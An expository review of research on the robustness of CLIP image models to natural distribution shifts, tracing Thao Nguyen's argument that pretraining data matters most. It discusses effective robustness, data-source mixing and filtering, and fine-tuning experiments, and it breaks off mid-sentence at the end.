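# Thao Nguyen's argument that distribution-shift robustness comes mainly from pretraining data

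## How CLIP's robustness was traced to its training data, 2020 to May 2022

Thao Nguyen, a machine-learning researcher who completed a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2026, argues that an image model's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images comes mainly from the data used in pretraining, its first, general round of training. In *Data as Foundation* (2026), Nguyen states the claim in its strongest form, that the relation between a model's accuracies on two test sets depends only on those test sets and the kind of training data, not on the model's architecture, the training method or the number of training examples.

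In May 2022, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced the unusual robustness of CLIP, a family of image-text models from OpenAI, to its training data in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Nguyen was not an author of that paper. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) credit its result as their starting point and extend it to six web datasets. Three of Nguyen's four co-authors also worked on the earlier paper. One of them, Ludwig Schmidt, co-chaired Nguyen's doctoral committee and co-wrote most of the earlier studies on which the argument rests, so much of the early evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

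### Natural distribution shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, that can lower a model's accuracy. Researchers usually measure its effect by comparing a model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set (reference accuracy) with its accuracy on a related but different test set (shifted accuracy). ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its 2012 competition version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

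A distribution shift is natural if the new test set consists of real, unmodified images, and synthetic if it consists of existing images altered with noise, blur or adversarial changes. Gains in robustness to synthetic shifts have mostly not carried over to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and correlated their robustness on the two kinds of test, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. The correlation with robustness to one natural shift was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

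Four natural shifts recur throughout the argument:

- **ImageNetV2** is a repeat of the original test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and followed the original labelling instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points. People label both sets about equally well.
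- **ImageNet-R** contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced it, a model with an error rate of 7.4% on ordinary images of those classes got 56.0% of the renditions wrong.
- **ImageNet-Sketch**, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, consists of sketch-like images that match the ImageNet test set in categories and scale.
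- **ObjectNet** shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The performance of object detectors fell by 40 to 45% on it, according to *ObjectNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset.

### How CLIP works

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce a contrastive loss, which is lower when a picture's numbers are similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained their 2021 models on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web.

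The trained model can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without further training on examples of the task. As described in OpenAI's *CLIP*, the user supplies only the category names. Each name goes into a template such as "a photo of a dog", the text encoder converts the sentence into numbers, and the model predicts the class whose numbers best match the image's. Zero-shot CLIP equalled the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of ImageNet's training examples.

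More surprisingly, CLIP lost less accuracy on shifted data than most ImageNet models did. Fang and colleagues put the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 at about 12 percentage points for most ImageNet models and about 6 for OpenAI's CLIP models. Years of work on training techniques had not produced a comparable gain in robustness.

### Effective robustness

Higher shifted accuracy does not by itself make a model more robust, because models with better reference accuracy nearly always do better on the shifted set too. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that subtracts the expected gain. They called it effective robustness:

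ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the reference accuracy of model f, and acc₂(f) is its shifted accuracy. The function β, fitted to a group of baseline models, gives the shifted accuracy expected of a baseline model with the same reference accuracy as f.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the baseline models fall on the line β(x) = 1.1x − 20, with accuracies in percent. (The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 is close to this: 1.11x − 20.2.)

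| Invented model | Reference accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy, β | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 57 | 63 | +6 |

B is 11 points more accurate than A on the shifted set, but it is only further up the same line. C is off that line but still less accurate than B on the shifted images, so a user who cared only about those images should pick B.

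For the baseline, Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. A straight line fit the results closely, with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet (a perfect fit has an r² of 1). Researchers usually draw these plots on rescaled axes that stretch out the regions near 0% and 100%, where results would otherwise be bunched together. Other researchers later criticized the use of ImageNet models as the baseline.

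The measure's inventors pointed out that a change can raise ρ while making a model worse on both test sets. They therefore paired it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes. On one test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. On average, they did better under the shift than their standard accuracy predicted, but worse than the models they were meant to improve.

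### Why most changes move a model along the line

Of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or altering the training images. These techniques gave little or no effective robustness on most of the natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several shifts, and it added just one or two points on ImageNetV2. Even this benefit was not consistent, as one model trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT dataset had an effective robustness of −0.23.

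ImageNet-R was a partial exception to the idea that only the data matters. A technique that combines two kinds of image alteration reached 11.2 points of effective robustness there without extra data, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7. Models trained on extra data still did best, at up to 29.1.

To test the effect of the amount of data separately from the kind of data, the same team trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Cutting the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125 had the same effect. However, every training set was smaller than ImageNet, and the team acknowledged that size might begin to matter only once a dataset is large enough for reference accuracy to be nearly saturated.

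In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with more than 3,000 models and several kinds of data. In one set of tests, they trained models on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and measured shifted accuracy on a later re-creation of its test set. They varied model size, optimisation algorithm, training length and the amount of training data, down to 1% of the full set. Each change moved the models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that predate deep learning also fell on this line.

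They also offered a candidate explanation, in a deliberately simple setting. Take two classes of examples, each example being a list of d numbers. The examples of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, both in a bell-shaped cloud of spread σ. A distribution shift rescales the centre, pushes it some distance b in a random direction Δ, and rescales the spread:

μ′ = aμ + bΔ, σ′ = cσ

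Let a linear classifier have weights θ, scaled to length 1, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ) before the shift and Φ((a θ·μ + b θ·Δ) / cσ) after it. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ is close to zero, on the order of 1/√d. Dropping that term leaves

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

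This is a straight line on rescaled axes, and its slope, a/c, does not depend on the classifier. A better training algorithm finds a better θ, which raises both accuracies.

The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ, and pretraining can break that condition. Data from another source may contain information about the direction of the shift, as thousands of drawings would for a shift to sketches, and a model trained on that data can then be above the line.

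Real data do not always follow the theory. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for wildlife photographs from camera traps but not for satellite images, and not for CIFAR-10 if they then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the task's own data). Some shifts had no line. On tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% reference accuracy had shifted accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend. The line still holds for many datasets, including the ImageNet variants on which the CLIP argument relies.

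### Five candidate causes

In 2020 Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably need new algorithmic ideas. CLIP seemed to be such an idea, and it was natural to credit its use of language, because a model trained to match images with sentences might learn more robust concepts than one trained to sort images into 1,000 classes.

CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in too many ways at once for anyone to be sure what made it robust. OpenAI's team had already found that architecture and model size did not affect its robustness. Fang and colleagues listed five remaining candidates: the size of the training set, the kind of data in it, the use of language during training, the use of language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They designed their experiments mainly to vary language and image source separately.

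| Training images | Class labels | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | On the baseline line | Roughly on the baseline line |
| YFCC-15M (Flickr) | Well above it | Well above it |

**Captions on ImageNet images.** To fill the top right cell, the team needed ImageNet photographs with the text their owners had originally written, but no such dataset existed. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and a 2011 release listed the web address of every image. The team used those addresses to recover titles, descriptions and tags, then removed images outside the 2012 training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs, and the text for 94% of them includes the name of the correct class.

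They then trained a CLIP model on the captions, and the same image encoder on the class labels. The caption-trained model was far less accurate overall, so the fair comparison is with label-trained models that were trained on fewer images and reached a similar reference accuracy. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
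|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Class labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Class labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

Models trained on captions did slightly better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on sketches. Neither difference resembles the advantage of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

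Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much, which could have hidden a benefit from language. To test this, the team took OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on the 400 million pairs, froze it, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not rise.

The opposite test removed almost all language from training on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. Fang and colleagues started with an image encoder pretrained on the pictures alone using SimCLR, a method that matches two altered copies of the same picture. To get labels, they searched each image's title and description for ImageNet class names or synonyms, and kept only the images with exactly one match. This left about 1.7 million images, 11.4% of the total. They then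 briefly trained the model on these images with ordinary classification.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then matched labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model has no text encoder, yet its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. It used language only through its labels, which came from searching captions for words. Together with the ImageNet-Captions model, which was trained with language but showed no robustness, this result is the strongest evidence in the paper. Fang and colleagues concluded that language helps indirectly, by letting people assemble a varied training set without paying anyone to label it.

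In over a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, the team reworded the prompt templates, removed them, replaced them with random words, swapped in other class names, and varied the number of templates from 1 to 80. Some variants increased effective robustness, but only by sharply reducing accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on both test sets. Its accuracy doesn't drop from one to the other, and that counts as robustness under this measure.

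Training on ImageNet with three popular image-only contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness. MAE, a non-contrastive method that trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image, produced more robust models from the same pictures, though they were much less robust than CLIP. The team called the source of MAE's robustness an open question. The result slightly weakens the claim that the training method makes no difference.

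### What the design left open

Fang and colleagues ran no new large-scale test of training-set size, the remaining candidate explanation. They ruled it out by citing subsampling experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues. On ImageNet, those experiments used at most 1.2 million images, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million, and Taori and colleagues had warned in 2020 about extrapolating to much larger datasets. The YFCC-15M results reduce this concern, since robustness appeared with less than a twentieth of CLIP's data.

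The experiments also don't fully rule out a role for the contrastive loss. Both of the main YFCC-15M models were pretrained contrastively, one with captions and one without. When the team trained a classifier on the matched labels from scratch, its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison. The experiments therefore show that a contrastive loss is not sufficient for robustness, but not that varied data would have been sufficient without one.

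The paper attributes CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but its experiments vary the source of the images, either ImageNet or Flickr at large, and these differ in many respects besides diversity. Two sources, one with under a million images, were not enough to show which property of the data produced the robustness, or whether other web collections would behave like YFCC-15M. Nguyen and colleagues took up these questions three months later, using six sources of at least five million images each.

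## Six web datasets compared and mixed, August 2022

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how much web sources differ in the robustness they give to CLIP, whether combining sources helps, and whether filtering a source with an existing model improves it. They kept the training method constant and changed the data, which consisted of image-caption pairs from six sources. They trained every CLIP model from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the usual contrastive loss, using OpenCLIP, an open-source version of OpenAI's method.

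| Source | Origin of the pairs | Pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 |
| LAION | Web pages from 2014 to 2021 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 15.5 |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image site, as of 2021 | 15.5 |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, mostly photographs of things other than people | 11.9 |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 |
| WIT | Wikipedia, English descriptions only | 5.0 |

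Each model gives one point on a plot of shifted accuracy against reference accuracy. To get a line for each source, the team trained models of different accuracy by varying the number of training pairs and the number of passes through them. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on the four natural shifts. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so the reference accuracy for those two counts only the shared classes.

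### No source was best on every shift

On ImageNetV2, models trained on each of the six sources fell on the same line, so testing only this shift would have made the sources look interchangeable.

The datasets differed on the other three shifts. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, as Wikipedia's images did not consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

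Differences in image content may explain some of these results. The random Shutterstock samples printed in the paper include vector drawings and icons, which ought to help with sketches, and RedCaps is mostly photographs, like ObjectNet. The team did not test these explanations, and the sources also differ in their captions, collection and filtering. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of source affects robustness, but not which property of a source is responsible.

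A source's line also doesn't determine how quickly its models move along it as they get more data. The team trained models on random subsets of each source, from 1 million to 15 million pairs, and found that error fell at very different rates. LAION and CC-12M had similar effective robustness on every shift but behaved differently when data was scarce. A source with a worse line could therefore still be the better choice if each additional million pairs raised accuracy faster.

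### Mixing the training data

Different sources help with different shifts, so the team tested whether training a model on several would combine their strengths. They first mixed YFCC and LAION, taking 7.5 million pairs from each to match the 15 million used for each source alone. The mixture's line fell between the lines of the two sources.

They then trained on all 30 million pairs, and the line was almost the same as for the half-sized mixture. This is the most striking of the mixing results, because the larger set contains everything in the better source, but the other 15 million pairs dilute it enough that the full set gives less effective robustness than the better source alone.

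The proportions did affect robustness. Nguyen plots mixtures of 15 million pairs, with 3, 5, 7.5, 10 or 12 million from YFCC and the rest from LAION. As the YFCC share grew, the line shifted smoothly from LAION's to YFCC's. Mixtures of YFCC and RedCaps behaved the same way. When the team combined 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources, the result was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift.

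The pattern also appeared without captions. The team trained ordinary image classifiers of three sizes on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The mixtures' lines again fell between those of the two datasets.

Fang and colleagues had attributed CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training data. If diversity just means drawing on more kinds of website, increasing it did not make models more robust in these experiments.

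However, "diluted" describes the line, not accuracy, so a model trained on 30 million pairs may still classify more sketches correctly. A mixture is also more robust than its least robust source. Someone who expects several kinds of shift and has no source that handles them all well might reasonably choose a mixture as a compromise.

### Predicting a mixture without training on it

The team also tried output mixing, which means training a separate model on each source and averaging the models' predictions. They took two CLIP models, one trained on YFCC and one on LAION, each after the same number of passes through its data, and averaged their logits, the raw scores a model gives each class. The averaged predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on equal amounts of both sources. Averaging six models, one per source, likewise matched the line of the six-source mixture.

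This means that searching for a good mixture takes much less compute. Six sources allow 57 combinations of two or more. Testing them all by input mixing would mean training 57 sets of models, whereas output mixing needs only the six single-source sets. The saving would be large at full scale, since one of OpenAI's training runs took 18 days on 592 GPUs.

The method also works when one of the datasets is already a mixture. The team averaged a model trained on 5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION with a model trained on 5 million pairs from CC-12M, and this predicted the line for a model trained on all 15 million pairs. A dataset builder with an existing model can therefore estimate how adding a new source would affect its robustness by training one small model on that source. This method predicts only the line, not how far along it the combined model would end up.

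### The theory in plain steps

Miller and colleagues had already shown, in a simple linear setting, why models might fall on a line. But their analysis used a classifier that did not depend on the training data, so it could not show how that data affects the line's slope. Nguyen and colleagues extended the analysis to include the training data.

As before, each example is a list of d numbers, and the two classes, here labelled +1 and −1, have opposite centres. Each data source has a direction vector θ, which points to the centre of the +1 class, and a number ρ, which is higher when examples scatter less around these centres. The reference test set has θ₁ and ρ₁, and the shifted test set has θ₂ and ρ₂.

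Training produces an estimate of θ. The simplest method is to multiply each training example by its label and average the results. This estimate equals θ plus random error, which shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. Other algorithms may have more or less error than averaging, and a factor ξ represents the difference.

To classify a new example, the model multiplies it by the estimate, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. The sign of the total is the prediction. Because the total combines many independent bits of noise, it follows a bell curve, and accuracy depends only on the curve's mean divided by its spread. Converting an accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, recovers that ratio, known as the probit score. For the two test sets, the scores are approximately

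Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = k · cos(θ₁,θ) · ρ₁

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = k · cos(θ₂,θ) · ρ₂

where k = ρ√(n/d) / ξ. The cosine measures how well two directions agree, from 1 if they are the same to 0 if they are perpendicular. Everything about the sample size and the algorithm is in k, which is the same in both equations. Dividing one by the other removes it:

slope = cos(θ₂,θ)ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁,θ)ρ₁)

In the paper's first theorem, the slope depends only on the two test sets and the direction of the training data.

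The published formula for k leaves out part of the noise in the test examples, so it wrongly implies that enough training data would bring accuracy to 100% even if the two classes overlap. Including that noise gives k = 1/√(1 + ξ²d/(ρ²n)), which levels off at 1 as training data grows. The two versions nearly agree when training data is scarce, and k cancels in both, so the error does not affect the conclusion above.

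Suppose, for example, that the test sets are equally clear (ρ₁ = ρ₂), with θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0, 1), and that all other coordinates contain only noise. Source A has direction (0.8, 0.6), so its slope is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Source B has direction (12/13, 5/13), so its slope is 5/12, or about 0.42. B is closer to the reference test set, but A is more robust. An equal mixture averages the two directions to about (0.862, 0.492), which gives a slope of about 0.57.

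| Training data | Slope | Shifted accuracy at 78.8% reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy at 94.5% reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.75 | 72.6% | 88.5% |
| Equal mixture | 0.57 | 67.6% | 82.0% |
| Source B | 0.42 | 63.1% | 74.8% |

Moving from the first accuracy column to the second doubles k. For source A, the two probit scores go from 0.8 and 0.6 to 1.6 and 1.2. Their ratio is still 0.75, so the model has moved along the same line. Under the published formula, doubling k would take four times as much data. The table also shows that dilution need not lower accuracy. The mixture at the higher reference accuracy gets 82.0% of shifted examples right, compared with 72.6% for the smaller model trained on A alone.

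Under the second theorem, a mixture's slope lies between the slopes of its two sources, provided that both sources do better than chance on the reference test. The mixture's direction is a weighted average of the sources' directions, so its slope is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are weighted sums of the sources' numerators and denominators. Under the same condition, such a fraction lies between the original two. In this linear setting, averaging the outputs of two models is the same as averaging their directions, which is why output mixing can predict input mixing.

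The theory also predicts that all lines meet at the accuracy of random guessing. The team could not confirm this for CLIP, because the lines they observed came from models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet. They suggested testing weaker models, and said that a different meeting point would mean the theory needed revising.

### Filtering with an existing model

The third theorem concerns filtering image-text pairs with an existing CLIP model, a practice that had worked better than expected. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) released 400 million pairs selected with one of OpenAI's CLIP models. They discarded any pair whose image and caption had a similarity score below 0.3. The larger LAION-5B, filtered in a similar way, began with about 50 billion pairs, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of CLIP filtering, and ended with 5.85 billion.

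LAION-400M was filtered using an OpenAI CLIP model. According to OpenCLIP's documentation, a CLIP model trained on it reached 62.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.2% for OpenAI's model of the same design, which suggests that one model can be used to select good training data for later ones. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION as now the most common dataset for open reproductions of CLIP.

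In the theorem, a builder has a noisy source and a pretrained model with a better slope than the source would give. The filter keeps each example with a probability that rises with its agreement with the pretrained model. Since the noise is the same in every direction, this selection changes the average example only along the pretrained model's direction. The filtered data therefore has the direction

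θ_filtered = θ_source + c · θ_pretrained

for some positive c. This is just a mixture, so the second theorem applies, and the new slope lies between those of the unfiltered data and the pretrained model. In the example above, filtering source B with a model that points in A's direction raises the slope from 0.42 to 0.52 if c is 0.5, and to 0.63 if c is 2. It can never exceed 0.75. Under these assumptions, a filter can pass on a model's robustness but cannot improve on it.

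Nguyen and colleagues described the theorem as theoretical evidence for this explanation of LAION's success, not a full justification. The theorem requires OpenAI's CLIP to have a better slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data, and they noted that nobody had yet shown this. Its setting also differs from real web data, where much of the noise consists of captions that have nothing to do with their images, rather than an even scatter around the right answer.

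Later accuracy figures are consistent with the theorem but don't test it. In one set of results from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for ways of selecting image-text data, keeping the 30% of a medium-sized pool with the highest CLIP scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 37.0% to 43.6% and average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 30.4% to 35.1%. Both would also have risen if the model had stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. On a small pool, however, keeping only the top 10% cut ImageNet accuracy from 10.2% to 3.5%, presumably because too little data was left.

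### How much the study proves about data

The experiments make a good case that the source of the data affects robustness. The architecture and loss were fixed, so neither can explain why Shutterstock and RedCaps lead on different shifts. But for the same reason, the experiments cannot show that architecture and loss matter little. That part of the argument rests on earlier work by Taori, Miller, Fang and their colleagues. The paper obscures this when it introduces its theory, by describing its plots as covering different architectures and training algorithms, even though every model trained on one of the six web sources had the same encoder and loss.

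The theory does not fill the gap, because it assumes, rather than proves, that every training algorithm finds the source's true direction on average and that algorithms differ only in how much random error they add. An algorithm that systematically favoured some features would break this assumption. If one halved the second coordinate of source A, for example, the estimate would centre on (0.8, 0.3), and the slope would fall from 0.75 to 0.375 with no change in the data. The theorem gives conditions under which the choice of algorithm does not affect the slope, but experiments would have to show whether real training methods meet them.

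Scale is the other concern. The six datasets were a small fraction of the 400 million pairs that OpenAI had used, and a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC reaches only about 33% on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues gave three reasons to expect their findings to hold for larger models:

- **OpenAI's own results.** The original CLIP paper had found reliable trends across models of different sizes, including on natural shifts. This supports the idea that CLIP models stay on a line as they grow, but those models all came from a single dataset.
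- **OpenCLIP's small models.** Models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer fall on the same line as OpenAI's. The plot behind this claim uses ImageNetV2, the one shift on which all six sources share a line, so it says little about whether the differences between sources persist.
- **Tests on subsets.** Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on just 1% of a dataset stay on its line, and 5 to 15 million pairs is 1 to 4% of 400 million. But that dataset was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small images in ten classes. The percentages are similar, but the settings are not.

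These make it plausible that each source's line extends to higher accuracies. None of them compares several sources at full scale, which the team said would be too expensive.

### Advice to dataset builders

The paper recommends testing a dataset on several shifts, since a single shift can hide large differences, as ImageNetV2 did. It also recommends evaluating each candidate source separately and taking more data from the better ones, rather than sampling at random from everything available, which does not produce a better dataset. Builders can use output mixing to narrow down which combinations to train on, and can filter noisy sources with a model that is already robust.

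The study found no source that was better in general, so a dataset builder trying to follow the advice to favour better sources has to decide first which distribution shifts matter. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that choosing individual examples or subsets from each source, instead of merging whole sources, might preserve their separate strengths, but they left that for future work.

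## Nguyen's later results on quantity and diversity, 2023 to 2026

The six-source study tested CLIP models zero-shot, without fine-tuning. People often fine-tune a pretrained model on their own task before using it, and the choice of pretraining data might matter less afterwards. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (July 2023), with Vivek Ramanujan and Nguyen as equal first authors, investigated this possibility. Its results are the hardest of Nguyen's to reconcile with the title *Quality Not Quantity*.

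### Fine-tuning on camera-trap photographs

The test task was iWildCam, in which a model sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras into 182 animal species. The team fine-tuned all models on up to 129,809 of these photographs. The reference test set comes from the same cameras on different days, and the shifted test set comes from other cameras. The team used a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, rather than plain accuracy.

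Ramanujan and colleagues compared their results with the two lines that Miller and colleagues had found on this task, a higher one for ImageNet-pretrained models and a lower one for models trained only on iWildCam. They changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, pretrained several standard image classifiers on each version, fine-tuned them, and checked where the new line fell. Besides ImageNet, they used iNaturalist, which has about 579,000 photographs of 5,089 kinds of living things.

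| Change to the pretraining data | Line after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images, from 150,000 down to 5,000 | Lower. 25,000 images still helped clearly, but 5,000 did not |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Slightly lower at 232 and lower again at 17, but still above no pretraining at 5 |
| Only animal classes, or only object classes | Same for both |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | Same |
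| Up to three times as many subtypes within each class, with the same total number of images | Same |
| iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | Same |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but above no pretraining |

The team concluded that the quantity of pretraining data mattered most, followed by label detail. Even 25,000 images helped, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning. However, every pretraining run made 90 passes through its data, so models with fewer images also trained for fewer steps. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more images from the effect of more training.

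Pretraining on the animal half of ImageNet gave slightly higher scores but no more robustness than pretraining on the object half, even though iWildCam contains only animals. Each half had about 600,000 images. Stray animals in the object photographs are unlikely to explain this result, since only 1.1% of images in a set of 20,000 ImageNet images with expert-checked labels had both animal and object labels.

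The images did need to look roughly natural. Pretraining on 150,000 pictures of ImageNet's classes that the team generated with Stable Diffusion worked as well as pretraining on the same number of photographs. At 1.2 million images, the generated pictures worked slightly worse, perhaps because they were less cluttered and their objects were more centred.

The benefit of quantity also seems to level off. Pretraining on the full iNaturalist collection, which has less than half as many images as ImageNet, gave the same line as pretraining on ImageNet. The team then fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million pairs from YFCC, 15 million from LAION, and OpenAI's 400 million, and all of them fell on that line. So more data helped among small datasets, but using hundreds of times more data than ImageNet brought no further gain in effective robustness.

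### How size can move the line

In the 2022 study, the data source determined which line a model fell on, and the amount of data determined where it fell along that line. For models fine-tuned on iWildCam, changing the amount of pretraining data moved the line itself, but switching between sources of natural images did not.

These results can both hold because a zero-shot model is trained only on its pretraining data, while a fine-tuned model is also trained on the camera-trap photographs. The amount of pretraining may affect how much the fine-tuned model relies on features specific to those cameras.

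Another experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs from LAION-5B and tested them zero-shot on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The tenfold increase in data did not significantly change the line for either test set, as expected from the 2022 study. They cautioned that an effect might appear only with much larger differences in dataset size.

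The 2022 theory suggests one possible explanation, though neither paper applies it to fine-tuning. In that theory, the number of examples cancels out because they all come from one source. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning resembles a mixture of two sources, so adding pretraining images would change the proportions and move the line. But by the same reasoning, different pretraining sources should give different lines, and YFCC, LAION and ImageNet all gave the same one.

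It is also possible that differences between sources don't show up on iWildCam even without fine-tuning, as was the case on ImageNetV2 in zero-shot tests. The CLIP comparison used only one fine-tuning task, so it can't show whether fine-tuning erased the differences or whether they would never have appeared under this shift.

The team acknowledged that results differed on other tasks. Pretraining did not change the line for satellite images, as Miller and colleagues had found, or for most pairs of image styles in DomainNet, a benchmark that includes photographs, sketches and infographics. One exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches, where merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed the whole benefit of pretraining. The same merging had made only a slight difference on iWildCam. Quantity therefore does not always matter more than label detail, and the team left open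 why pretraining changes the line for iWildCam at all.

They advised finding a few sources that make models robust on the target task, then collecting as much data from those sources as possible. This approach still involves choosing sources, but it gives quantity more weight than the 2022 paper did.

### Translating the captions that filters discard

In other work from this period, Nguyen studies whether the data that filters discard could improve a model. The image-text studies use DataComp, a data-selection benchmark she helped build. Participants choose a pool size of 12.8 million, 128 million or 1.28 billion image-text pairs, and at each size everyone starts from the same lightly processed web data. They can select or alter the data, but must use the same model design, training settings and compute. DataComp measures the resulting dataset's quality by the zero-shot performance of a CLIP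 model trained on it, across 38 tasks.

This design isolates the effect of data on performance. It is less suited to measuring effective robustness, because each dataset normally produces only one model, which gives too few points to fit a line.

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) found that a standard filter favored English captions, which made up only about a third of their 128 million pairs but a majority of the highest-scoring ones. They then machine-translated every caption into English and filtered the pool again. The share of pairs with originally non-English captions in the top-scoring fifth rose from 42% to 57%.

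They then trained CLIP models on several versions of the data. In the table below, accuracy under shift is the average over six test sets, including the four described earlier, and the gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Training data after filtering | Training length | ImageNet | Under shift | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | Standard | 28.3% | 23.6% | 4.7 |
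| Original captions | Standard | 31.6% | 26.0% | 5.6 |
| Translated captions | Standard | 32.9% | 27.5% | 5.4 |
| Original and translated | Standard | 33.6% | 28.0% | 5.6 |
| Original captions | Ten times longer | 42.3% | 34.5% | 7.8 |
| Original and translated | Ten times longer | 45.6% | 36.9% | 8.7 |

At the standard length, combining original and translated captions raised both accuracies by 2 points compared with original captions alone, so the gap between them stayed at 5.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues treat accuracy under shift as a proxy for robustness and report a gain, but these figures do not by themselves show higher effective robustness. This conclusion is an inference from the published accuracies, because they did not calculate effective robustness. The gap is not a substitute for that calculation, since the English-only model has the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy on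 both measures.

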